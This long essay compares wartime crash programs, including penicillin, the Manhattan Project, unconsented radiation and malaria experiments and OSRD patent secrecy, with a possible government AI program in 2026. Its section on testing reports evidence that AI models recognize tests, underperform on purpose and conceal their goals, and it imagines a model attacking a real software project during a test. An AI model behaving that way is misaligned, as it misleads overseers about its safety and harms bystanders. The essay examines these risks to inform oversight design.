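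Wright Langham, a Los Alamos biochemist, used the results of the injections to build a model for estimating a worker's exposure, and laboratories still use a modified version. But the safe limit came from experience with radium and from animal experiments. In 1949, American, British and Canadian experts recommended cutting it from 1 microgram to 0.1. Langham objected that this could add millions of dollars to construction costs at Los Alamos and argued that the experts had misread some of the evidence. In January 1950 the AEC settled on 0.5 micrograms at a meeting for which there are no minutes. Langham may have been right about the science, but no one outside the AEC could check whether cost had influenced the decision.

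### The 1947 memo

Early in 1947 the AEC had to decide whether to release a report on two of the Chicago patients. A declassification officer warned in February that releasing it could lead to a "devastating lawsuit". On April 17, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC sent Oak Ridge a memo titled *Medical Experiments on Humans*. He wanted officials to classify as secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The memo exempted treatments that benefited patients and did not mention national security.

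That same month the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, ruled that experiments on patients had to have some prospect of helping them, and that two doctors had to certify each patient's consent. All 17 earlier plutonium injections broke these rules, so AEC policy required the reports to stay secret, as ACHRE explains. Doctors gave the last injection to a patient later in 1947. Of the 16 patients' charts still available, only his contains a record of consent, and the doctors probably did not tell him that the injection could not help him.

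Such research continued after the new rules. From 1953 to 1957, doctors in Boston injected uranium into eleven dying patients, including an unconscious, unidentified man. In 1973, researchers examined surviving patients who had been injected with plutonium without telling them why, and misled one patient's doctor about the purpose.

### Testing the wartime defense

Researchers at the time argued that their subjects were volunteers. That defense is strongest for Terre Haute, where officials wrote down the risks and forbade promises of pardon, although the $100 payment was a lot of money to a prisoner. At Stateville, the chance of early parole put more pressure on men to join. These incentives do not prove that the men's choice was unfree, since people outside prison also take risks for money, and a complete ban would have denied prisoners a chance to help that many seem to have valued. Harcourt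 observes in *Making willing bodies* that prisoners could become citizens again by giving their bodies to the war effort. The defense does not apply to Guatemala, and it fails for most of the plutonium patients.

Alving and others also appealed to shared sacrifice. Soldiers, many of them draftees, were risking their lives, so it seemed fair to ask prisoners to accept a bout of malaria. But that reason applied only during the war. Only three of the 18 plutonium injections took place before Japan surrendered, the Guatemala experiments began almost a year afterward, and those at Stateville continued for another 29 years. The planners also chose people who were easy to supervise and in a poor position to complain, rather than sharing the burden widely.

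The claim that the research saved lives is better supported for Stateville than for Terre Haute or Guatemala, and the plutonium results helped protect workers. The Terre Haute experiments could not have saved many lives, because gonorrhea seldom kills, and the Guatemala experiments produced no preventive that doctors adopted. Useful results can excuse deception only if it was necessary to get them. ACHRE found that deceiving the plutonium patients was unnecessary, because people had written to the AEC offering to take part in radiation research. Doctors could have kept the word "plutonium" secret and still told patients that the injection might cause cancer and would do them no good.

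These experiments can be criticized even by the standards of the 1940s. Richards had required informed volunteers in 1942, and the AEC adopted its consent rules while it was hiding experiments that had not met them. Defenders have a point that the criticism applies modern standards to the use of patients, whom doctors then often used in research without asking. *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments*, Los Alamos's own account by Moss and Eckhardt, also stresses the pressure to protect workers from a metal that nobody understood.

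### Open and secret experiments

| Experiment | People | Consent | Public knowledge | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terre Haute | 241 | Written, with risks explained | Published in 1946 | 1944, infection unreliable |
| Stateville | Several hundred | Volunteers, some hoping for parole | Press coverage from 1945 | 1974, doubts about prisoners' consent |
| Guatemala | 1,308 exposed | None | 2010 | 1948, follow-up until 1953 |
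| Plutonium | 18 | None or misleading for nearly all | Partial reports from the 1950s, names in 1993 | 1947, after new AEC rules |

The Stateville research was conducted openly, yet it lasted far longer than the secret experiments. The public admired it in 1945. *The Stateville penitentiary malaria experiments* (2013) traces how commentators first called it a model of ethical research and later came to treat it as a classic case of abuse. That change of opinion had an effect because critics in the 1970s knew about prison research and could demand an end to it.

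Fear of publicity led officials at Terre Haute to seek legal advice and use consent forms before the experiment, but it led AEC officials to classify reports after experiments had taken place. The commission thinks that working in Guatemala appealed to researchers partly because lawsuits and bad press seemed less likely there.

Secrecy also kept people from seeking medical advice or compensation. *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs*, a 1986 report by the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power, described the plutonium injections but drew little attention. In 1993 Eileen Welsome of *The Albuquerque Tribune* identified five of the patients, and the outcry led President Clinton to appoint ACHRE. The government later paid $4.8 million to settle lawsuits over the injections, according to *A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado*.

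By the time ACHRE published its final report in October 1995, it had identified nearly 4,000 radiation experiments that the federal government sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive material and probably harmed nobody, but records were often too poor to tell. In its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*, the committee recommended apologies and compensation for people from whom officials had withheld information to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. It also found that the government could still conduct secret research on people, in some cases without their informed consent.

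## How the programs compare, and what they left to civilian industry

All eight programs hurried, but they differed widely in how they protected people against mistakes.

| Program | Margin kept | Test shortened or skipped | Gain from secrecy | Cost of secrecy | Wide civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | Synthesis as a second route | Controlled trials | Little, as the basic science was public | Firms withheld chemistry; embargo slowed other countries | 1945 |
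| Radar and proximity fuze | Safety clock in the fuze | Bombers flew hand-built radar sets | Surprise against U-boats | Bombers lost while Window waited | Late 1940s (radar) |
| Malaria drugs and DDT | Thousands of candidate drugs | Long-term studies of DDT | Firms submitted compounds in confidence | Almost two years lost on a promising drug | DDT 1945, chloroquine about 1950 |
| Project 523 | Researchers took the drug before patients | Animal safety tests | None that lasted | Up to seven years' delay, poor records | 2006 |
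| Manhattan Project plants | A third more fuel channels, remote sites | Pilot plants | Germany and Japan learned nothing useful | Staff did not know of a deadly hazard | Reactors and enriched fuel, late 1950s |
| First bombs | Factor of 1.6 or more against igniting the air | Nuclear test of the uranium bomb | Surprise | No warning to people under the fallout | None |
| Plutonium after 1945 | Little at first; filters at Windscale | Plutonium checks on Mayak's workers | Rivals knew less about output | Neighbors learned of releases decades later | Power stations from 1956 |
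| Human experiments | Prompt treatment at Terre Haute, often none in Guatemala | Consent, more often than any test | Officials avoided lawsuits | Subjects could not seek care or compensation | Malaria findings by the 1950s |

### Why some mistakes did more harm

Managers in a hurry quickly fix a fault that stops their work, as they did when the first Hanford reactor shut itself down. Cancers from fallout and the damage from DDT took years to appear, and by then the programs had met their deadlines and their managers had moved on. To find such slow harm, someone must record who was exposed and check on them later, which nobody did in New Mexico.

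Lot testing protected the users of penicillin and fuzes, but it works only if the fault is in the product and an affordable test can detect it. Nobody can sample the fallout from an explosion before it happens. Managers had to protect people from dangers like that in advance, through distance, spare capacity or a delay.

It also mattered whether the people at risk could complain. The villagers on the Techa and the patients injected with plutonium could not, because they did not know what was happening to them. But complaining was not always enough. When American submariners reported failing torpedoes, the bureau that judged their complaints had also designed the exploder.

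Penicillin makers answered to the FDA, which did not make the drug and could refuse to release it. The Atomic Energy Commission had no such outside check at Hanford, as the Green Run showed.

These conditions tended to occur together. Most faults in penicillin showed up quickly, and an outside inspector could test for them, while the Guatemala experiments had no comparable protection. Eight programs are too few to show which condition mattered most.

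### Patents and jobs after OSRD

Economists have measured OSRD's lasting effects by comparing the fields and places that received a lot of its money with those that received little. Sampat and Gross traced the agency's 2,254 contracts to 2,740 patents. They ranked fields of technology by the share of American patents from 1941 to 1948 that came from OSRD contracts. For the top and bottom quarters, they then compared how many US patents American and foreign inventors obtained before and after the war.

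OSRD funding increased American inventors' patenting in heavily funded fields by an estimated 50 to 60 percent, and the effect lasted for decades. It was weaker in fields where OSRD had been less active. The estimate compares American inventors with foreign ones, and funded fields with unfunded ones. If, hypothetically, American inventors' patents tripled in a heavily funded field and doubled in an unfunded one, while foreign inventors' patents doubled in both, American patents in the funded field would be 1.5 times what the other comparisons predict. The estimated effect of OSRD would then be a 50 percent increase.

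The same researchers compared American counties. *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, reports that patenting in the most heavily funded counties and fields surged during the war, fell back to prewar levels when it ended, and later began a long rise. In communications and electronics manufacturing, a doubling of a county's OSRD patents in the 1940s was associated with 60 to 65 percent more jobs in the 1970s. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) adds that the number of new companies in such industries also grew faster in these counties over the next thirty years.

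The money may have gone to places and fields that would have done well anyway. OSRD deliberately favored strong contractors, and Gross and Sampat report that more than a third of its funding went to two of them, MIT and the California Institute of Technology. The comparison with foreign inventors partly answers this objection for fields of technology, because if radar and electronics had been about to advance anyway, foreign inventors should have moved into them just as fast.

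The comparison is imperfect. Britain had its own wartime radar program, which would make the measured effect of OSRD too small. But war damage may have held back European inventors most in expensive fields such as electronics, which would make the effect look too large.

The evidence about places is weaker. NBER reports that the growth was concentrated in counties that had patented heavily in the same fields before the war. OSRD seems to have strengthened existing centers, so these results give little reason to think the same money would have created new ones elsewhere.

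Cold War military spending could also explain the long rise, since much of it went to the same industries. Gross and Sampat report preliminary evidence against this, because the growth did not depend on how many government-funded patents a place produced after the war. But a count of patents would miss the finished equipment the armed forces bought, and Gross and Sampat themselves describe the military as a crucial customer for the new radar and electronics industries. OSRD probably started some of this growth, but the later purchases may have been necessary to sustain it.

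### Medical research and new drugs

Patents are a poor measure of OSRD's effect on medicine. Many doctors disapproved of patenting medical research, and Sampat counts only 81 patents from CMR contracts, compared with nearly 2,500 scientific articles. *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) therefore measures that effect through articles, new drugs and textbooks. It sorts 5.5 million articles from 1930 to 1970 by subject and compares subjects that had at least one CMR contract with those that had none.

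CMR support had the largest effect on subjects that researchers had mostly neglected before the war. The number of articles published on these subjects each year rose by 50 to 100 percent relative to unsupported subjects. A chart in NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II* (2025) shows the increase peaking at nearly 100 percent in the early 1950s and still at about 60 percent in 1970. Research on well-established subjects also grew during the war but had returned to about its 1940 level by 1970. Research on malaria drugs rose sharply during the war and then fell back.

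Drug companies benefited too. In the 1950s, one or two more new products a year appeared in the types of drug that CMR had worked on than in other types. Antibiotics cannot explain the whole difference, because the result was similar when Gross and Sampat left out drugs against infections. The new work took several years to reach doctors. By the early 1950s, a leading medical textbook had expanded its coverage of CMR's subjects by 20 to 30 percent more than its coverage of others.

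Pfizer is the clearest example of a company that the war changed. It was known before the war for citric acid, but it discovered an antibiotic of its own in 1950 and became a major drug company. Gross and Sampat report that it applied for an average of 3.4 patents a year from 1930 to 1945 and 42.8 a year by the 1950s.

CMR may also have backed subjects that were already growing. The established subjects were, so their wartime growth is weak evidence of CMR's influence. The neglected subjects had grown little before 1940, so the result for them is more convincing. To check whether war alone could have caused the growth, Gross and Sampat also looked at research on the medical problems of the First World War, when the government had no program like CMR. That research did not grow in the same way. This supports their view that funding and coordination mattered, though scientists in 1918 also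 had fewer discoveries to build on.

### What patent secrecy cost

While OSRD paid for research, the Patent Office kept much of the resulting technology secret. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) puts the number of wartime secrecy orders at about 11,200, or roughly one for every 25 patent applications. From 2005 to 2015, the rate was about one in 5,000.

Imposing a secrecy order was much easier than lifting one. Any one of the four agencies that reviewed applications could have an invention kept secret, but all four had to agree before the office would lift an order early, a process that took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe". Inventors had no right of appeal and faced up to two years in prison if they disclosed their work. National Cash Register risked losing its patent rights in Britain because the American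 order forbade it to pursue an application there. The government lifted nearly all the orders together on November 30, 1945.

Comparing secret and public inventions directly would be misleading, because reviewers picked out the important ones to keep secret. Economists often judge a patent's influence by how many later patents for related inventions cite it. The secret patents eventually received about 2.6 more citations than others from the same field and year, compared with an average of 4.6. At face value, that would suggest secrecy makes an invention more influential.

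Gross instead compared long periods of secrecy with short ones. Because most secrecy orders ended on the same day, an invention from 1940 had usually been secret for years and one from 1945 for only months. He measured each group against public patents from the same field and year. Among firms without OSRD contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference was largest in citations from patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded. Gross concludes that long secrecy deprived the country of a generation of follow-on inventions but did not make inventors forget the original ideas permanently.

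This result holds up fairly well against the objection that secret inventions were unusual. Patents that officials reviewed but left public show no similar pattern, so the review itself was not the cause. Officials also do not appear to have become more selective, which would have made the secret patents of 1945 better than those of 1940. They approved secrecy for about 40 percent of the applications they reviewed in 1945, up from 25 percent in 1941. A more serious limitation is that patents did not list citations until February 1947, so any earlier follow-on work is missing. Gross also left out the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which stayed secret much longer, so his estimates do not apply to atomic technology.

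Secrecy also led companies to move away from patenting in heavily restricted fields. This shift lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and those without OSRD contracts. Firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross doubts this because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

He also searched the catalogs of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. A typical catalog contained about 10 percent of the terms from public patents. The 1944 and 1946 editions contained almost none of the terms from secret patents, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. For these products, secrecy seems to have delayed sales by a few years at most.

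OSRD's contractors show no measurable loss of citations. According to NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), contractors could sometimes get permission to share a secret invention for their war work. They also had a paying customer. Firms outside the program faced the same secrecy without those advantages. Radar and electronics received some of the most OSRD money and some of the most secrecy orders, so they grew after the war despite the secrecy. The studies cannot show how much faster these fields would have grown without it.

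Whether the orders protected the country is harder to measure. Gross found that new technical words from secret patents became much more common in books after 1945, which he takes as a sign that the policy worked. But one of his examples is "penicillin", which newspapers and medical journals had discussed openly during the war. Books probably used the word more after 1945 because the drug had gone on sale. Other wartime censorship was also in force, and word counts in books cannot show what German or Soviet agents knew.

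### Famous successes and missing comparisons

Famous successes cannot show how often crash programs succeed. The statistical studies partly avoid this problem because they cover nearly all of OSRD's contracts, including those that failed. Gross and Sampat describe CMR's wartime results as mixed but find large effects afterward. However, OSRD as a whole succeeded, in a rich country that won the war and was never invaded, so its record is poor evidence of what a weaker agency, or one on the losing side, would leave behind.

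The record of harm is also selective. The Guatemala experiments and Hanford's iodine releases came to light only because records survived, and other programs may have hurt people without leaving records. The cases therefore cannot show how common these harms were, but they are better evidence of how particular failures happened. Documents and measurements can establish why a reactor stopped, for example.

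The hardest question is what the same scientists would have done in peacetime. Suppose two fields each produce 100 patents a year, and a crash program moves a fifth of the inventors in one field to the other. The favored field now produces 120 patents and the other 80, a 50 percent gap, but the total is still 200. The estimated effect of OSRD on patents could in principle come entirely from such a shift. The estimate is good evidence that OSRD changed the direction of American invention for decades, but not that it increased the total.

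The war took people away from other work. By October 1941, before the United States had entered the war, OSRD's research had involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists, according to Gross and Sampat. Total American patent applications fell by almost half by 1943. The loss was smaller during the COVID-19 pandemic, when new trials of drugs for other diseases fell by about 5 percent, according to a study Gross and Sampat cite.

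One objection is that the war prevented other inventions, which nobody can list. This objection is weakest for penicillin, because peacetime researchers had already had years to develop it. In the summer of 1941, thirteen years after Fleming noticed the mold, the United States did not have enough of the drug to treat one patient.

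## What carries over to a mobilized AI program

The crash program for penicillin had a lot to speed up, but private companies are already developing AI very quickly, and more than a billion people use it. A mobilized AI program, in which a government directed, funded or took over the development of the most capable systems, would need justifications other than speed, such as keeping the technology from rivals or making it safer.

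### What the US government was doing in late 2026

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. This would be a crash program because it would have a technical goal, a rival to beat and public money. Congress has not set one up, but the language has spread. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says of the race, "We intend to win it."

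The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, mostly pays scientists to use AI in their research. It is not a crash program, though it often draws the same comparison. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) counts 297 projects at 369 institutions, on subjects such as designing nuclear plants and simulating the electric grid. Although the department had a new supercomputer running in less than a year, the mission aims to double the country's scientific productivity within ten years, and its director, Darío Gil, calls it "a decade-long endeavor".

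The Genesis Mission is also short of money. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, partly in computing power and access to models. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap the department's Genesis work at about $468 million. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took about 0.4 percent of the country's annual output, which would be well over $100 billion today. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil, the mission's chief, disputes reports that its money is coming out of other research.

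On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order that deals largely with cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order directs agencies to protect federal systems against attacks that use AI. The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government examine their top models up to 30 days before release. It disclaims any power to require licenses or advance approval, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

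Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that the government was choosing which companies could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that the government approves private releases. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry had begun to miss the previous administration's approach to regulation.

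The order and the forced withdrawal control the release of models that companies have already built, so neither is a crash program. They more closely resemble the Patent Office's wartime secrecy orders, which officials could impose easily and inventors could not appeal, and the FDA's testing of penicillin. But drug makers knew which tests their penicillin had to pass, whereas the White House finished its AI framework in August and had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October Conner was still asking which models the framework covered. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

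A developer could train a model to pass a test it knows about, which is a good reason to keep some of the tests secret. That risk does not explain hiding which models the framework covers.

People have also discussed public ownership of AI companies, but ownership alone would not create a crash program. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 without asking for a board seat, and Intel's managers kept running the company. A government might also be able to take over AI companies' work without owning them. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government claimed enough computing power, nobody else could train the most advanced models. Not everyone agrees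 that the law allows this.

### Arguments for a government program

The commission's argument resembles Conant's in 1942. If the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, losing a few months to a rival could matter more than any amount of wasted money. Despite the name, its plan looks more like OSRD than the Army's factories. The commission wanted multiyear contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data center companies, and priority for their supplies.

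Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to begin automating AI research within a few years, which might squeeze a decade of progress into a year or less. He thought a startup could not protect such a system from foreign spies and should not be in command of it. He expected the government to take charge, perhaps through a joint venture with the companies. He also argued that a country with a lead of a year or two could spend part of it making the system safe, but that a lead of one or two months would be too short for this.

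Treating a lead as a safety margin measured in time is reasonable up to a point, but the wartime programs give the idea only limited support. A lead gives managers the chance to be careful, but someone still has to make them take it. By the end of 1944 the Manhattan Project's leaders knew that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and they did not slow down. Hanford did start cooling its fuel for longer after the war, but only after several months in which it released more iodine than ever.

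Hastings-Woodhouse tries to solve that problem in advance by describing how to build a central project that can stop, without taking a position on whether such a project is a good idea. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, but more senior people would have to approve a longer halt. The project would also stop at fixed points, such as before it trains a model, before staff use the model for their own research and before the model gets access to new systems. At each point, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could let them continue only by a supermajority vote.

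A single government project could apply the same limits to everyone under it, an advantage over competing companies. A company that pauses risks losing to a less careful competitor, and Anthropic's safety policy has allowed it to lower its safeguards in that situation. Foreign rivals would still put pressure on the project as a whole.

Hastings-Woodhouse also admits that convincing safety cases for very advanced models may not be possible by the time someone can train them, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A government that had started the project to beat China would find pauses hard to accept. Much would depend on the board's independence. The Atomic Energy Commission both owned Hanford and set its safety rules, and in 1949 it suspended its own precautions for the Green Run.

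An Apollo-style effort would be civilian and mostly public. The best argument for it is NASA's response to a fire that killed three astronauts during a launchpad test in January 1967. Because the deaths were public, NASA could not quietly carry on. It did not fly another crew for more than twenty months while engineers redesigned the spacecraft, and it still met President Kennedy's goal of reaching the moon by the end of the decade. The comparison is weaker in other ways, because researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI and, unlike a moon landing, an AI system could be stolen and copied. The Apollo model might suit a large public program of safety research better than a race to build the most capable system.

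### Arguments against one

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that an American Manhattan Project for AI would provoke the danger it was meant to prevent. The original project stayed hidden from Germany and Japan, but a modern one would need enormous data centers that satellites can see. China would have good reason to think that losing the race would threaten its security, and it could respond by stealing the technology, sabotaging the project or even attacking the data centers. The paper instead proposes that each side deter the other from making a reckless bid for control, while both keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists.

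This is a serious objection to an open race, and it weakens Aschenbrenner's argument, since a lead provides no margin if it invites an attack. But deterrence would require each government to recognize when a rival's project had become intolerable, and AI development may offer no sign as clear as the first nuclear test. The objection also doesn't rule out other kinds of government program, such as one that protects companies from theft.

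Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued that people should be free to innovate without first asking permission. On that view, a single government program would replace many competing ideas with one and give officials a reason to suppress the rest. The history of penicillin partly supports this. Nobody needed a patent license to make it, and competition helped bring the price down from dollars to cents. But the drug companies kept their chemistry secret from one another until an OSRD contract required them to share it, and an outside agency tested what they sold.

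Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, points out that the people, inventions and money for AI are mostly in private companies, whereas the government of 1942 was the only customer for an atomic bomb. A government could hire or take over those companies, but it could not start from scratch without them.

Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is misdirecting AI policy. The heads of AI companies release products rather than launch weapons, and the harm comes later, when other people misuse those products on a large scale. Nothing in the nuclear world resembles that public release. Gibbons still finds the comparison useful as a warning about leaving huge decisions to one person. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and a few chief executives have similar control over the release of powerful models. A government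 program would not necessarily fix this, since it might move the decision from a chief executive to the president.

Some of this disagreement is about facts that nobody knows yet. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) summarizes a RAND strategy paper that lists five of them, including how close dangerous AI is, whether governments can restrain it by agreement and whether one country could gain a decisive lead. RAND advises spending money now to keep several options open. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares the current American approach to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

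### How much to hold in reserve

Keeping options open takes resources before anyone knows whether the options will be needed, as Hanford's spare fuel channels did. With AI, it is hard to decide how much margin to keep. Physicists could measure the margin in neutrons at Hanford, and in energy when they checked whether a bomb could ignite the air. There is no accepted model of how an advanced AI system would fail, so there is no comparable unit for its margin. Even a number might be misleading, as it was at Castle Bravo, where the designers had left a reaction out of their calculations.

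Hastings-Woodhouse mentions the American rule that a reactor's designers must show they expect a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate how often a meltdown would occur by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, but AI developers have no comparable list of parts.

A mobilized AI program can still limit how much it scales up between tests. In 2025 OpenAI's safety policy called for new tests whenever a model's effective computing power (which also counts improvements in method) doubled. Anthropic's policy called for them at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If a program scaled up 64-fold, those rules would trigger six, three and two rounds of testing, respectively. More frequent tests leave less room for a sudden change to go unnoticed, and they don't depend on knowing how the system will fail. Hastings-Woodhouse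 also wants staff to report worrying abilities well before those abilities reach the level at which the project would have to stop.

A hypothetical program must finish within twelve months, using 1,200 units of computing power. If its planners copy Hanford's margin of a third directly, they schedule nine months of work with 900 units and hold back three months and 300 units for retesting.

At the end of the nine months, the model fails its final test because of a dangerous fault. Each attempt to repair and retest it takes a month and 100 units. Half of the repairs work. When a repair fails, the test detects the fault 80 percent of the time. Each attempt therefore has a 50 percent chance of producing a sound model that passes, a 10 percent chance of a faulty model that passes, and a 40 percent chance of another failed test.

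| Months in reserve | Sound model passes | Faulty model passes | Nothing to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| 6 | 83% | 17% | 0.4% |

A longer reserve makes the program much more likely to finish, but one in six models that pass the test is faulty, however long the reserve is. If the test caught 95 percent of the remaining faults, that share would fall to one in 21. The planners would do better to use part of the reserve to improve the test.

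When xenon shut down the reactor at Hanford, the operators could not have missed the problem, and they knew that more fuel would overcome it. A flaw in an AI model may go unnoticed, and more computing power might make the model more capable without fixing the flaw.

A reserve of a third could also be too small. If the fault came from the main training run, and that run took 600 of the 900 units, the 300 units in reserve would not be enough to repeat it. To leave room for a full repeat, the planners would have to cut the original plan to 720 units, with 480 of them for the main run, and hold another 480 in reserve. The reserve would then be two-thirds the size of the plan, about twice Hanford's proportion.

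Even then, the reserve might not survive until the program needed it. Once DuPont had built the extra channels into the reactor, a manager could not repurpose them. But a manager can move spare computing power to training a larger model the same day, and one who is behind schedule will be tempted to. Someone who is not responsible for the deadline should control the reserve. The program's leaders must also accept that they may have nothing to release at the end of the twelve months.

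### Testing a system that may recognize the test

Lot testing worked for penicillin because the FDA could judge a whole batch from a sample. A rabbit's fever in the test didn't depend on whether the penicillin was meant for a patient. Sampling is even easier with AI, since every copy of a model is identical, but a model's behavior depends on its situation, so it may act differently in a test than in use. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell when they are being tested, and that they may then perform badly on purpose or conceal their goals.

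More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they can do harm. Suppose testers give a model a live internet connection and turn off its cybersecurity safeguards to see what it would do. If it submits malicious code to a real software project, it could harm people who have nothing to do with the test.

If a newer model attacked less often in the same test, the testers still could not be sure it was safer. It might only have recognized the test, in which case the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

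The Trinity test also exposed people who had not agreed to take part, though its planners at least chose a remote site. The software equivalent is to cut the test off from the internet and give the model imitation targets. This protects outsiders but makes the test easier for the model to recognize. A program would probably need both isolated and live tests, with the isolated ones first and people ready to stop a live test quickly.

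Two features of penicillin testing still look useful. First, the FDA checked every lot because manufacturers kept changing their methods. AI companies also change their models often, so approval of one version is weak evidence about the next. Second, the agency that could reject a lot had not made it. A 30-day examination before an AI model's release could serve a similar purpose if the examiners had the power to block the release. But 30 days would be too short to find harms that develop slowly, such as the effects on people who have relied on a model for a year.

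### What to keep secret

The case for secrecy is stronger for AI than it was for most wartime technology, because a thief who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, has the whole product. German engineers needed about two years to turn a captured magnetron into a working radar. Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors to make the plutonium. Stolen weights would run as soon as someone loaded them onto suitable computers. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined government from stealing weights unless their own government helps. This is one of the best arguments for some kind of state role.

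Secrecy around an American AI project might protect a lead of only months, whereas the Manhattan Project's lead over the Soviet Union lasted four years. Developers in several countries publish the weights of capable models, and the best of these models are Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are public.

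Secrecy also gets in the way of safety, because outside examiners need access to the work. Oak Ridge's staff learned of the danger in their storerooms only because a physicist from Los Alamos insisted on visiting. An AI program that let each team see only its own work could repeat that mistake, since the people training a model might not know what another team had discovered about its behavior. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes stronger legal protection for whistleblowers and a channel for staff to dispute safety decisions anonymously through a representative. Current American law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which would be hard to prove for a risk that experts disagree about.

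A program could guard a model's weights closely and still be open about hazards, as Britain was when it banned milk from farms around Windscale. For example, a government could announce that a model had attacked a real project during a test, and say what changes had been made since, without giving anyone the means to run the model. Some findings would be harder to publish safely, because a precise account of how a model got around its safeguards could help someone else get around them. The program could share those findings with cleared examiners outside the program.

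### When civilians already have the technology

The wartime programs gave their results to civilians at the end, whereas a mobilized AI program would begin with the technology already in public use. The government could delay a new model, as it did with GPT-5.6, or take one away, as it did for nineteen days in June 2026. But it could not take most of the supply before civilians had come to depend on it, which is what the Army did with penicillin.

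A government takeover would disrupt services that people and businesses use every day, unless the government left existing models alone and took charge only of new ones. The program might also need many of the chips and engineers that support those services, much as OSRD drew physicists away from other work. A large program would compete for them with the hospitals, banks and laboratories that are already customers.

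Rare harms can also affect many people when an AI system has a huge number of users. The wartime case reports on penicillin were too few to reveal its rare fatal allergies. Similarly, if an AI system seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 people would probably miss the problem, but among a billion users it would harm 10,000 people.

A government that already decides who gets a new model first could borrow the method of Keefer's penicillin committee. It would start with a limited group of users who agree to report failures, then widen access as the reports come in. The reports would have to go to someone outside both the company and the program. The first users would also have to resemble the later ones, because a model that behaves well for a few banks and cybersecurity firms might behave differently with children or with people trying to misuse it.
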